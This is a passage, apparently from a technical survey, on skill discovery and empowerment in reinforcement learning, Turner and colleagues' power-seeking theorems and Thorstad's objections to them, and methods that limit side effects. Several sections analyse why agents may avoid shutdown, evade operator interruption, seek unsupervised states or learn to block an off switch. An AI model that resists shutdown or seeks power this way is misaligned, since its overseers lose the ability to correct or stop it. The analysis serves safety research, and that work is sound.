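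Now suppose the agent's reward is the potential empowerment of each state, again over two moves. From the hall it can reach eight final places, so the hall is worth log₂ 8, or 3 bits. The pit and the rooms are worth zero. If the agent keeps moving and γ is 0.9, staying in the hall earns 3 bits at every step, for a discounted total of 30. Going through a door earns 3 bits once and nothing afterwards. The agent therefore goes right and stays in the hall.

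| | Skill learning | Potential empowerment as reward |
|---|---|---|
| Places the trained policy can reach on request | 9 | 1 |
| Where the agent ends up | A different place for each skill | The hall |
| Final places still open to it there | 8 for one skill, 1 for the others | 8 |

The agent in the right-hand column seeks options without using them. Its policy only has to find the hall and stay there, and contains no instructions for reaching a particular room. Calculating its reward does require taking the routes to the rooms into account.

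Skill learning lacks an incentive to keep options open partly because each run ends after one skill. Suppose instead that the agent starts a second skill wherever the first one ended, and that the objective counts the information from both. If the first skill ends in the pit or a room, the second can add no information, but if it ends in the hall, the second can add up to 3 bits. The agent can then produce 16 distinguishable sequences, eight that reach a dead end straight away and eight that pass through the hall. It attains the maximum of log₂ 16, or 4 bits, by staying in the hall half the time during the first skill, compared with one time in nine when there is only one skill. Methods that restart the agent after every skill, or score each skill separately, do not create this incentive.

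### When the agent can be shut down

The pit could also represent the agent being switched off. Under the mutual-information objective, one of the nine skills would then switch the agent off, because being off is as recognizable as being in a room. An agent rewarded for potential empowerment would never switch itself off, because that would reduce its future reward to zero.

Whether a skill-trained agent avoids shutdown can depend on whether the software treats shutdown as the end of an episode or as one more state. DIAYN's reward is positive for recognizable skills, so the agent loses reward if an episode ends early. With nine perfectly recognized skills, each step earns log 9, or about 2.2 nats, and switching off after 10 steps of a 100-step episode would forfeit about 198 nats. If the episode continues and the agent keeps earning the reward in the "off" state, it loses nothing.

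It also matters who decides on the shutdown. Suppose an operator switches the agent off with probability 0.1 after each move, whatever the agent is doing. After two moves, 19 per cent of runs have ended in the "off" state, which gives no information about the skill. For eight skills that start in the hall and would otherwise end in eight different places, the mutual information therefore falls from 3 bits to 0.81 × 3, or 2.43 bits. It would return to 3 bits if the skills could reach eight distinguishable places where the operator could not switch the agent off. The objective therefore rewards the agent for avoiding random interruptions, but not for avoiding a shutdown it chooses as part of a skill.

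Interruptions are worse for an agent rewarded for potential empowerment. They lower the value of the supervised hall to 2.43 bits and may also end the agent's stay there. With γ at 0.9, the expected total is 12.8 bits in the supervised hall and 30 in an identical hall without an operator. The agent would choose the unsupervised hall even if getting there took eight steps without reward, provided the operator could not interrupt the journey.

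### Where an empowerment reward leads in small worlds

In the hill example, climbing to the peak is option-seeking. Ji and colleagues also calculate potential empowerment in several small grids. For each start state, they generate hundreds of random rewards and find the best occupancy for each. They then use the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to find how often the agent should use each behaviour to maximize the mutual information. The result is a lower bound on potential empowerment, because random rewards may not uncover every useful behaviour. They use these estimates as the reward for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to find where an agent would go.

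In an open 5-by-5 grid, potential empowerment was highest in the centre, and the trained policy went there. The skills calculated from the centre spread over the whole grid.

A second 5-by-5 grid had a hallway with a key at the top. The agent could enter the areas beside the hallway only while carrying the key. It started at the bottom, walked up to get the key and went back to the centre. From the centre, it could reach many more cells with the key than without it. Of these results, the key experiment comes closest to showing an agent that acquires power, because the agent first obtained something useful and then went to where it was most useful. Nothing in the grid could take the key away, so the experiment did not test whether the agent would protect its options.

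The doorway experiments used grids of 8 by 8 cells, with a wall that had a narrow opening either in the centre or in a corner. The discount determined which cells had the most empowerment:

| Discount | Average run length | Opening in the centre | Opening in a corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 step | Highest at the opening | Highest in the middle of each side |
| 0.95 | 19 steps | Highest at the opening | Highest at the opening |

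In a grid whose two sides are joined by a doorway, an agent in the middle of one side can reach many nearby cells in a step or two, so the middle is best when only the near future counts. Over longer runs, the doorway is better because the agent can reach either side quickly from there. The same reward can therefore lead an agent to different places depending on how far ahead it looks.

The hitting-time lemma expresses this advantage in terms of repeated attempts. The agent starts many runs from s_0, each of which stops at a random time, and H is the number of runs until one stops in a particular state s_+. Ji and colleagues prove that

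E_pot(s_0) = max E[log E[H(s_0→s_+)] − log E[H(s_0→s_+|z)]]

The agent draws a new skill for every run in the first H and uses skill z every time in the second. The outer average is over skills and the states they lead to, and the maximum is over skill-conditioned policies. In the hall, if only the final place after two moves counts, an agent that picks one of eight skills at random needs eight runs on average to end in a given place, while an agent that always uses the right skill needs one. The difference in logarithms is log₂ 8 − log₂ 1, or 3 bits.

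The lemma holds because a state with probability p takes 1/p runs to hit on average, so the ratio of the two hitting times equals the ratio of probabilities in the mutual information. These hitting times are measured in whole runs rather than steps. To measure time within a single journey, Ji and colleagues define a variant in which the agent draws a new skill at each random stopping time and continues from where it is. The empowerment of the first skill is then how much knowing that skill reduces the temporal distance on average. On the same two grids, this variant also has its highest values at the openings.

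All these grids have at most 64 cells and fully known dynamics. They show that an empowerment reward can lead an agent to fetch a tool or stand in a doorway, but they provide no evidence about whether a neural network trained on estimated empowerment would do so in a larger environment.

### Power as average success

The best-known theorems about power-seeking use a different measure. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define the power of a state by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over a distribution of possible rewards:

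POWER(s,γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E_R[V*_R(s,γ) − R(s)]

V*_R(s,γ) is the highest expected sum of discounted rewards from s when the reward function is R. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the agent cannot change the state it is already in. The factor in front puts the result on the same scale as the reward for a single step.

Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. An agent in the pit can only stay there, so the pit's POWER is the average reward of one state, 1/2. An agent in the hall can settle in whichever of eight places has the highest reward. The average maximum of n such numbers is n/(n + 1), so the hall's POWER is 8/9.

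POWER and empowerment both increase with the number of outcomes, but at different rates. If the hall gave access to 1,000 places instead of eight, its POWER would rise only from 0.89 to 0.999, while its empowerment would rise from 3 bits to almost 10.

Turner and colleagues argue that empowerment can miss some kinds of control. Suppose an agent passes through a red or a blue room and ends in one of two gardens. In one environment, each room leads to a different garden. In another, the agent can reach either garden from either room. Empowerment over two moves is one bit in both, because it depends only on the final garden. But POWER is higher in the second, where the agent can choose the better room and the better garden independently. Turner and colleagues suggest that measuring the information in whole trajectories might remove the discrepancy.

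### The symmetry argument

Whether most rewards favour the hall depends on what "most" means. Turner and colleagues take a reward function and consider every way of reassigning its values to the states. They say an action "tends to be optimal" if, for every reward function, at least as many of these rearrangements favour it over the alternative as favour the alternative over it.

In the example, swapping the values of the pit and the hall turns any reward that makes left strictly better into one that favours right. Before the swap, going left is worth more than going right and staying in the hall forever. After it, staying in the hall is worth what the pit was worth before, so right is better. The reverse fails for a reward given only in room 3, which favours right both before and after the swap.

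The general result is that right tends to be optimal for every discount factor γ if two conditions hold. First, the states open to the agent on the right must contain a copy of those on the left, meaning that swapping pairs of states turns every pattern of visits on the left into one available on the right. Second, the two actions being compared must be the agent's only way to reach either group of states. The size of the advantage varies with γ. With independent uniform rewards, right is best half the time when γ is near 0, because only the next state counts, and 8/9 of the time as γ approaches 1.

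Exact copies are rare in complicated environments. A second theorem, for agents that maximize their long-run average reward, only requires comparing the sets of states or cycles in which an agent can end up. A shutdown state that the agent can't leave is one such ending, and most environments offer many others, so avoiding shutdown is better under most rewards. In Turner and colleagues' Pac-Man example, touching a ghost ends the game immediately, but staying alive keeps thousands of endings available. Staying alive is therefore typically better, even if the reward is unrelated to the usual score.

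These results concern which way optimal policies go when options differ, and they don't imply that an agent will keep its options open. An optimal agent that gets its reward in room 3 goes to the hall and then through the third door, giving up the other seven places. Moving to the state with greater POWER is not always optimal either. In one small environment, a move north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and a move northeast leads to one with 2/3. The northern state has more options, but it is a detour for most rewards, so north is optimal only a third of the time.

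### Why skill learning falls outside the theorems

The theorems concern the best policy for a reward that depends only on the state. In skill learning, the reward also depends on the skill, and it changes as the discriminator learns. Eysenbach and colleagues showed that at an exact optimum each skill is the best policy for some state-based reward. This does not extend the theorems to skill learning, because they describe what holds for most rearrangements of a reward across states, while the mutual-information objective selects only some behaviours and does not give every rearrangement equal weight.

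In the pit-and-hall example, an agent that picks one of its nine skills at random goes right eight times in nine, which matches the proportion of uniform rewards that favour right in the long run. The two match because the agent has one skill for each outcome. With only two skills, the maximum mutual information is one bit, and the agent can reach it with one skill that enters the pit and one that stays in the hall, in which case it goes right half the time.

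No such statistical argument is necessary for potential empowerment, because the incentive to seek options is part of the objective. The value of potential empowerment in each state is a fixed reward, so one can calculate directly which states the agent will prefer.

### Objections and replies

Turner and colleagues caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, that agents seldom observe the full state, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, by Turner and Tadepalli, addresses the restriction to optimal policies by considering agents whose choices range from optimal to random. Their argument depends on whether changing a parameter, such as the reward, can redirect the agent to different outcomes.

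Suppose an agent chooses among the nine places with probabilities proportional to exp(reward), and one place has a reward of 1 while the others have 0. It goes left 25 per cent of the time when the reward is in the pit, and 9 per cent when it is elsewhere. This agent is far from optimal, but it still usually goes right. The example assumes that the agent chooses among outcomes. If it chose its movements at random, it would go left at the start half the time, however many doors there were on the right.

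In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner called maximizing an objective an unnatural frame for producing the alignment properties one would want from a transformative AI agent, and said this view drew on the power-seeking paper. He doubts that maximization is a good way to design agents, which is compatible with the theorems being correct.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to using such theorems as evidence of existential risk. One of his objections is that counting rearrangements of an agent's values gives weak evidence of what the agent will do, because it acts on the values it has. An agent that gets its reward in the pit goes left, even if eight out of nine ways of moving that reward would send it right. The count would be informative if training could easily have produced any of the rearranged rewards, but that needs a separate argument.

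Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some rearrangements may be more likely than others and that designers try to specify good rewards, but they argue that it may still be hard to find a reward without a harmful incentive to seek power. Because symmetry alone cannot establish how likely each mistake is, the theorems support this worry only to the extent that designers' mistakes resemble random rearrangements.

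Thorstad's next objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can move freely but which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most rewards favour entering it, so offering it to agents could avoid the danger. One could reply that a sophisticated agent would regard all the dream states as much the same. But then counting states is a poor guide to behaviour, which also undermines the argument that agents avoid shutdown.

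The objection applies even more directly to potential empowerment. If 20 connected dream rooms replace the pit, each room is worth log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits, over two moves, while the hall is worth 3 bits, so the agent enters Dreamland and never leaves. If the observer cannot tell the dream rooms apart, Dreamland is worth zero and the agent goes to the hall. What an empowerment-seeking agent counts as power therefore depends on which differences between states the designer includes in its observations. To work as a safety measure, Dreamland would have to offer more distinguishable outcomes than the rest of the agent's environment, which is easy to arrange in a grid but may be difficult in the real world.

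Thorstad also distinguishes between what would help an agent achieve a goal and what it will actually pursue. Money would help most people, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. An argument for catastrophe has to show that agents would seek enough power to permanently disempower humanity. The definition of POWER doesn't establish this, since an agent that wants to help people also gains from being in a better position to do so. Thorstad cites formal work by Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer other agents to interact with.

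Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents that value the distant future tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They present this as an extrapolation and say that they do not yet understand formally when power-seeking disempowers other agents. The theorems treat everything outside the agent as fixed dynamics, so they cannot show a conflict between agents with different aims. Thorstad's criticism is well founded on this point. The result about shutdown is stronger because it assumes only that shutdown is a dead end and that the agent has enough alternatives.

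The comparison with the bank robber is less reassuring for an agent rewarded purely for potential empowerment, because that agent has no other values to restrain it. Its gains diminish, since each additional bit requires twice as many reachable outcomes, but it can always gain from a state with more options, unlike an agent that gets its full reward in room 3.

### When a skill library receives a task

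Turner and colleagues also define a version of POWER for agents that don't know the best policy for every reward. It averages the return of the policies the agent would actually use. In their example, the agent has an astronomical number of actions and ends in one of five final states after two moves. Random exploration soon finds three of these states, but reaching either of the other two takes one particular action on the second move, which the agent is very unlikely to discover. With uniform rewards, the agent's long-run POWER is 1/2 if it acts at random, 3/4 once it knows how to reach three of the states, and 5/6 once it knows how to reach all five, even though the environment doesn't change.

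Skill learning increases power in this sense. Before training, an agent in the pit-and-hall environment that ignores the reward earns 1/2 on average. After learning a skill for each of the nine places, it can choose the best one and earn 9/10. Training improves the agent's competence but doesn't change its potential empowerment, which is a property of the environment. Modirshanechi and colleagues similarly describe goal sensitivity as reflecting both how controllable the environment is and how competent the agent is at pursuing goals.

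The task then determines how the agent uses its skills. If the agent earns a reward in room 3, it selects the skill for that room and gives up its other options. If it earns one point for every step it stays switched on, it selects any skill except the one that switches it off. The incentive to stay on comes entirely from the task, but the skill library makes it easier to act on, because a higher-level policy only has to try nine skills instead of discovering a sequence of movements.

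The skill library may also contain behaviours that nobody intended to train. Suppose the agent can block the operator's off switch, and the observer can see whether it is blocked. Blocking the switch is then a distinguishable outcome, so a sufficiently large set of skills may include it. Under a uniform prior, the agent would use this skill no more often than any other during pretraining. But a later task that rewards staying on would give the agent a reason to protect its options with a skill it had already learned.

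A limited library can also prevent an agent from keeping its options open. With eight skills, the mutual information can reach its maximum of 3 bits even if no skill ends in one of the nine places. If that place is the hall, no single skill waits there, even if a later task would reward waiting for more information. A higher-level policy could still wait there, but only if it can interrupt a door skill in the hall and then choose to stay put.

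The experimental evidence that agents seek options comes from agents whose reward includes empowerment. Neither Ji and colleagues nor Schneider and colleagues measured whether an agent trained only on skills avoids dead ends or resists interruption. The skill-learning experiments described above measured coverage, how well an observer can distinguish the skills, and performance on later tasks. Conclusions about whether skill-trained agents protect their options therefore rest on constructed examples. A direct test could train skills in an environment with a dead end and an operator's switch, then count how often the agent gives up its options before and after it receives a task. Comparing episodes that end at shutdown with episodes that continue after it would separate the effect of the mutual-information objective from that of the training procedure.

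## Restricting what the skills control

Because mutual information rewards any recognizable difference between skills, training can also produce changes that nobody wants, such as a blocked off switch.

An agent that can walk to any of four corners, and may break a vase on the way, can make four skills fully recognizable by sending each to its own corner and leaving the vase intact. It can also use only two corners and break the vase under two of the skills. The mutual information is 2 bits either way. With eight skills the maximum rises to 3 bits, but the agent can reach it only by breaking the vase under half of them, because each skill needs its own combination of corner and vase state. Adding skills ensured coverage of the 100-cell corridor in the same way.

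*Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (Rho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that skills can differ in more ways without doing anything meaningful when the agent's body is more complex. The methods below add information about which differences matter.

### Assigning skills to variables

The most direct approach is to list the state variables and give each its own part of the skill. Hu, Stone and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, split z into components z^1, …, z^N, one for each variable or group of variables. An agent learning to drive might have separate components for speed, steering and headlights. Their method, DUSDi, maximizes

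Σ_i [I(S^i;Z^i) − λ I(S^¬i;Z^i)]

where S^i is variable i and S^¬i is all the others. The first term makes each component control its own variable, and the second penalizes it for leaving traces in the rest. Hu and colleagues set λ to 0.1. It has to stay below 1 because moving one object may require using another as a tool, and a larger penalty could cancel the reward for doing so.

DUSDi's skills scored between 0.71 and 0.86 for disentanglement in three environments, on a scale from 0 to 1. DIAYN scored below 0.02 with the same multi-part skills. On 13 later tasks, DUSDi beat earlier skill methods on most of those that required controlling several things at once. It performed about as well as the earlier methods with a simulated walker, whose tasks mostly involve moving the whole body.

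However, the second term penalizes side effects only when they differ between skills. *Focused Skill Discovery* (Colaço Carr, Sun and Allen, 2025) gives the example of a robot arm next to a cup of coffee. If some gripper skills knock the cup over and others don't, the cup's state gives information about the skill, and DUSDi applies a penalty. The penalty disappears if no skill knocks the cup over, but also if every skill does.

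They therefore penalize the change itself:

r = Σ_{i in V} r_i − ℓ(changes in variables outside V)

V contains the skill's target variables, and r_i is the reward from an existing method, such as VIC, DIAYN or LSD, applied to variable i alone. The penalty ℓ is zero if every other variable has the same value as at the start. In the experiments with VIC and DIAYN, the penalty for the largest possible change in one variable was 10. The reward for perfect recognition among 16 equally likely skills is at most log 16, or 2.77 nats, so large changes to other variables are a poor way to make a skill recognizable.

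Colaço Carr and colleagues tested the method in three small gridworlds, with 16 skills that each had one target variable. The agent's position was also a variable, so when using skills for fetching an object, the agent learned to return to where it started.

| Environment | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FourRooms, with a tool in each room | Collect all four tools | Focused skills and DUSDi about equal |
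| ForageWorld, with two resources and three plants that die if the agent walks over them | Collect two units of each resource without killing a plant | Focused skills clearly better |
| MudWorld, with treasure in a patch of mud and a puddle for washing | Collect the treasure and leave fewer than five muddy cells | Only focused skills succeeded |

Agents with the original, unfocused skills failed at these tasks. In FourRooms, the team also ran every possible chain of skills up to a certain length and counted the different states where they ended. Focusing multiplied this coverage by 5.3 for VIC, 2.7 for DIAYN and 3.0 for LSD. DUSDi's coverage was similar, so the improvement probably comes from having a skill for each tool rather than from the penalty.

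The penalty mattered when the task reward was incomplete. In one test, the ForageWorld reward left out the plants and the MudWorld reward left out the mud on the floor. Agents with focused skills still completed the full task, while the others earned the incomplete reward and caused damage that it didn't penalize. In MudWorld, focused skills without the penalty failed even when the agent received the true reward.

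These results depend on how the designers assigned the skills. In ForageWorld, four skills targeted the resources, twelve targeted the agent's position and none targeted the plants. The agent therefore learned to leave the plants alone in every skill before it was given any task. The experiment shows that a designer can state such a preference once, during pretraining, instead of repeating it in every task reward, but not that the agent can work out for itself what to leave alone.

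The penalty also compares each state with the state at the start of the skill, not with what would have happened without the agent. If a candle burns down by itself, the agent is penalized for the change and could reduce the penalty by blowing the candle out. None of the three gridworlds has variables that change on their own.

### Variables on a real robot

*Divide, Discover, Deploy* (Cathomen, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) uses assigned variables on ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, with a separate skill-learning method for each group of variables. METRA suits position, because the robot can keep moving away from its starting point, while DIAYN suits bounded quantities such as body tilt.

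They also added a "style" reward for a stable posture and gave the policy weights that determine how much each part of the reward counts. A user can change these weights after training to make the policy more cautious. Penalties on joint torques and speeds apply to every skill.

The style reward reduced the share of steps with unwanted thigh contact from 4.04 to 0.03 per cent. It also made the skills for position and heading easier to tell apart, so in this case greater safety did not require less distinct skills. After training entirely in simulation, the real robot could walk, turn, crouch and tilt on command, and combine these movements.

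In a simulated navigation task over rough ground, a higher-level policy using these skills reached the goal in 80 per cent of runs. It succeeded in 87 per cent with a hand-tuned walking controller instead of the skills. METRA on its own reached 30 per cent, and a version with DIAYN for both position and heading reached 4 per cent. Success varied widely between training runs, so the gap to the hand-tuned controller is uncertain.

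Naming a variable for the skills to control determines what the robot changes but not how it does so. When Cathomen and colleagues added the position of a 10-kilogram box to these variables, the robot rarely learned to walk up to the box and push it. The pushing skills it did learn often relied on violent collisions.

### Learning from people

People can often recognize bad behaviour even if they can't list the variables involved. *Controlled Diversity with Preference* (2023) is an early method that uses human preferences to regulate which skills an agent learns. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, explain that it first identifies desirable regions and then learns skills for reaching goals inside them. The agent may still behave badly on its way to those goals.

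Their own method, HaSD, judges the whole route. A person compares two short clips of behaviour, and a network learns a reward r̂ that predicts the answers. If the predicted rewards of two clips add up to 3 and 2, the model gives the first a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. The agent then maximizes

(φ(s′) − φ(s))ᵀz + α r̂(s,a)

The first term is the distance reward from LSD, and α sets the weight of the preferences. A higher α generally gives better-behaved but less varied skills. In a second version, the policy receives α as an input, so a user can choose the balance after training.

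One test used a round room with four hazardous areas. After pretraining, a higher-level policy learned to reach random goals using a reward that did not depend on the hazards. SMERL, one of the methods compared, maximizes the learned reward first and then adds variety.

| Skills | Goals reached | Cost of entering hazards |
|---|---|---|
| LSD | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| HaSD | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| SMERL with preferences | 68.9% | 3.9 |
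| DIAYN | 23.9% | 23.9 |

HaSD nearly halved the cost with almost no loss of success, though the agent still entered the hazards. With only 40 comparisons, its skills were no better aligned than LSD's. Most of the preferences came from a formula rather than people. For the human test, the researchers themselves made 1,400 comparisons in about an hour and used them to train a reward model, which then supplied the preferences during HaSD's training.

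The agent also has to perform a behaviour before anyone can reject it. HaSD begins with a phase in which α is zero, because early behaviour is too incoherent to compare. Preferences can make the finished skills safer, but they don't protect the robot or its surroundings during this phase.

Preference comparisons become inefficient when the agent should learn several activities. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) replaces them with labels. A person marks each clip as "irrelevant" or assigns it to a category such as running or jumping. Part of z specifies a category, and the agent gets a higher reward when a learned classifier assigns its behaviour to that category. In the paper's model, each preference question concerns one category, so its chance of being informative is inversely proportional to the number of categories,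 while a label's chance stays the same as categories are added.

Experiments in a round room supported this argument. HaSD covered the desired sectors much less well once there were four or more, while the new method, SRSD, covered as many as 16 fairly evenly. Relevant behaviour may also be rare. When clips were chosen at random, only 15 per cent of the labels for a simulated quadruped and 2 per cent for a hopper named a relevant activity. Choosing clips with the classifier raised the share above half for every robot.

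SRSD outperformed several unsupervised methods on benchmark tasks, but the comparison favours it because the relevant categories were the tasks themselves and the simulated labels came from the task rewards. HaSD, which also received feedback, is a fairer comparison. SRSD was clearly better than HaSD after further training on each task, but not when the agent used its skills unchanged. In another test, the researchers provided 400 real labels in about 20 minutes and obtained skills similar to those from simulated feedback.

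*Do's and Don'ts* (2024) guides skill discovery with a network trained on example videos of desirable and undesirable behaviour, rather than with answers to questions. The videos don't need to include actions or rewards, but in the experiments they had to come from the same environment as the agent, and such footage is not readily available for real applications.

Hussonnois and colleagues describe another option, safety-aware skill discovery, in which a "safety critic" learns from constraints set by the user and steers the skills away from violations. They object that the method cannot adapt to dangers the user did not foresee.

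### Choosing the kind of diversity

Instead of ruling out particular changes, a user can redefine what makes two skills different. In *VendiRL* (Lintunen, 2025), the user supplies a function k that gives the similarity of any two skills, with k = 1 for identical ones. The reward is the Vendi Score, a measure of the effective number of different skills:

exp(−Σ_i λ_i log λ_i)

where the λ_i are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities divided by the number of skills. For two skills, the eigenvalues are (1 + k)/2 and (1 − k)/2. The score is 2 if the skills have nothing in common, 1 if they are identical, and 1.75 if their similarity is 0.5.

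The score can also evaluate skills from other methods. Lintunen used a function based on how much the skills' paths overlap, and measured 2.6 effective skills for eight random ones and 7.6 after mutual-information training. Different functions produced visibly different skills when the score was used as a reward. One, based on the direction of the average position, spread the skills around a circle, while another made them differ in how much ground each covered.

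All these experiments took place in a simple two-dimensional space. A poorly chosen function can also bring back the problem of trivial differences. For example, if the function gives only the direction from the centre, skills that stay a millimetre from the centre can count as fully distinct.

### Partners and games

Other people or agents can also determine which skills are worth learning. In Ahmad and colleagues' cooking-game example, an agent can make its skills recognizable through habits of its own. Their method, PASD, trains each skill with many different partners and learns a representation in which states from the same skill are similar across partners, while states from different skills are far apart. PASD rewards the agent for this pattern and for the team's success. In the game Overcooked-AI, it did better than earlier methods, including with partners modelled on human players.

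This does not fully rule out the original shortcut. A habit that looks the same with every partner would earn a high contrastive reward. The incentive to cooperate must therefore come at least partly from the team's reward, which is a task reward.

Rho and colleagues use competition instead, training the agent against earlier versions of itself. In their method, GGSD, a higher-level policy selects one of five or six skills every ten steps, and a lower-level policy carries it out. Both receive the reward for winning, and the lower-level policy also receives a DIAYN-style reward for skills that a discriminator can recognize. The discriminator's input covers only the agent's own body, so the opponent's behavior can't make a skill recognizable.

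The four games were sumo and fencing for simulated ants, air hockey for robot arms and boxing for humanoids. Four people each played five games of sumo against the trained agent and won two of the 20 in total. In another test, people selected the skills themselves to get through a maze and push a cube, with no further training. This test is better evidence of reusable skills than the sumo results, since an agent can win without having skills that people understand.

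Even a game rule that takes only a few lines of code determines what the agent becomes good at. The boxing robots learned by hitting each other's heads and torsos. Competition filters out behaviour that doesn't help the agent win, but it can leave harmful behaviour that does.

### What the guidance costs

Each of these methods brings back some of the task knowledge that reward-free training was meant to avoid. Cathomen and colleagues acknowledge that a user still has to choose the variables, the algorithms, their settings and the safety rewards. Earlier methods also required such choices. DADS relied on x–y position, and Lintunen points out that users commonly decide how many skills to train, which features to include and what counts as diversity. The added effort is easiest to justify if many tasks share the same skill library, since writing a reward may be simpler for a single task.

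A list of variables protects only what is on it. If ForageWorld also had a flower bed that the state did not record, the agent would receive no penalty for trampling it. The penalty could even lead to more trampling, because an agent that avoids the plants might walk through the flowers instead. A penalty can discourage an agent from blocking its off switch only if the switch is one of the variables. Hu and colleagues show that software can extract variables from images, but someone still has to decide which ones the agent should leave alone. A person watching clips could notice the flowers without having listed them, provided the camera shows them and the agent has already stepped on them.

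Restrictions can also remove skills that a later task needs. If a farmer wanted the plants cleared, none of the focused skills in ForageWorld would clear them, and the agent would have to learn how from the task reward. SRSD is similarly limited because it learns only behaviour that people find meaningful. Hussonnois and colleagues consider this desirable when the aim is aligned behaviour, but the restriction also excludes useful movements that nobody has a name for.
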